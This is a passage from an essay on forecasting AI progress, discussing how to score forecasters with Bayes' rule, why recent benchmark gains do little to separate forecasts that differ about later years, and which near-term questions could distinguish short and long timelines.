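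Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's revenue forecast for frontier AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may even turn out to be too high. Forecasters were ultimately asked about transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world, and those who underestimated progress on benchmarks haven't yet been shown to have underestimated progress toward that.

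### From eighteen months to several decades

Bayes' rule also applies to scoring forecasters. If one view gave an outcome a 40% chance and another gave it 10%, and the outcome occurs, the odds favoring the first view over the second should be multiplied by four. The record of the past 18 months therefore counts against forecasters whose long timelines assumed that models would soon stall. It should make people take the faster trend more seriously for the next year or two.

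A capability advance does little to separate forecasts that disagree only about later years. One forecaster might expect fast progress until 2028, when growth in computing power slows, and then a long wait for transformative AI. Another might expect fast progress to continue until transformative AI arrives in 2031. Both would have given the results of 2025 and 2026 the same probabilities, so those results can't favour either forecast, even if they showed large advances.

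Errors also grow with the length of the forecast. Someone who misjudges the pace by 20% is wrong by less than four months about something 18 months away, but by four years about something 20 years away. Forecasters can learn from an 18-month forecast and try again, but nobody has made enough scored 20-year forecasts to know whose methods work at that range.

Even with a good forecast of AGI, we wouldn't know when the economy will change. A few dozen Metaculus users have forecast world economic growth five years after AGI. Their median is 7.4% a year, more than double the usual rate of about 3%, but they put a quarter of the probability below 3.4%, which would mean growth had hardly changed.

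Forecasters could learn more from the next few years by choosing questions on which people with short and long timelines now disagree. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2031 should expect AI to be doing a large share of the work of an entire occupation unsupervised by 2028, and someone who expects it in 2050 probably shouldn't. If both recorded their probabilities in advance, the outcome in 2028 would shift the odds between their forecasts more than another benchmark record could.
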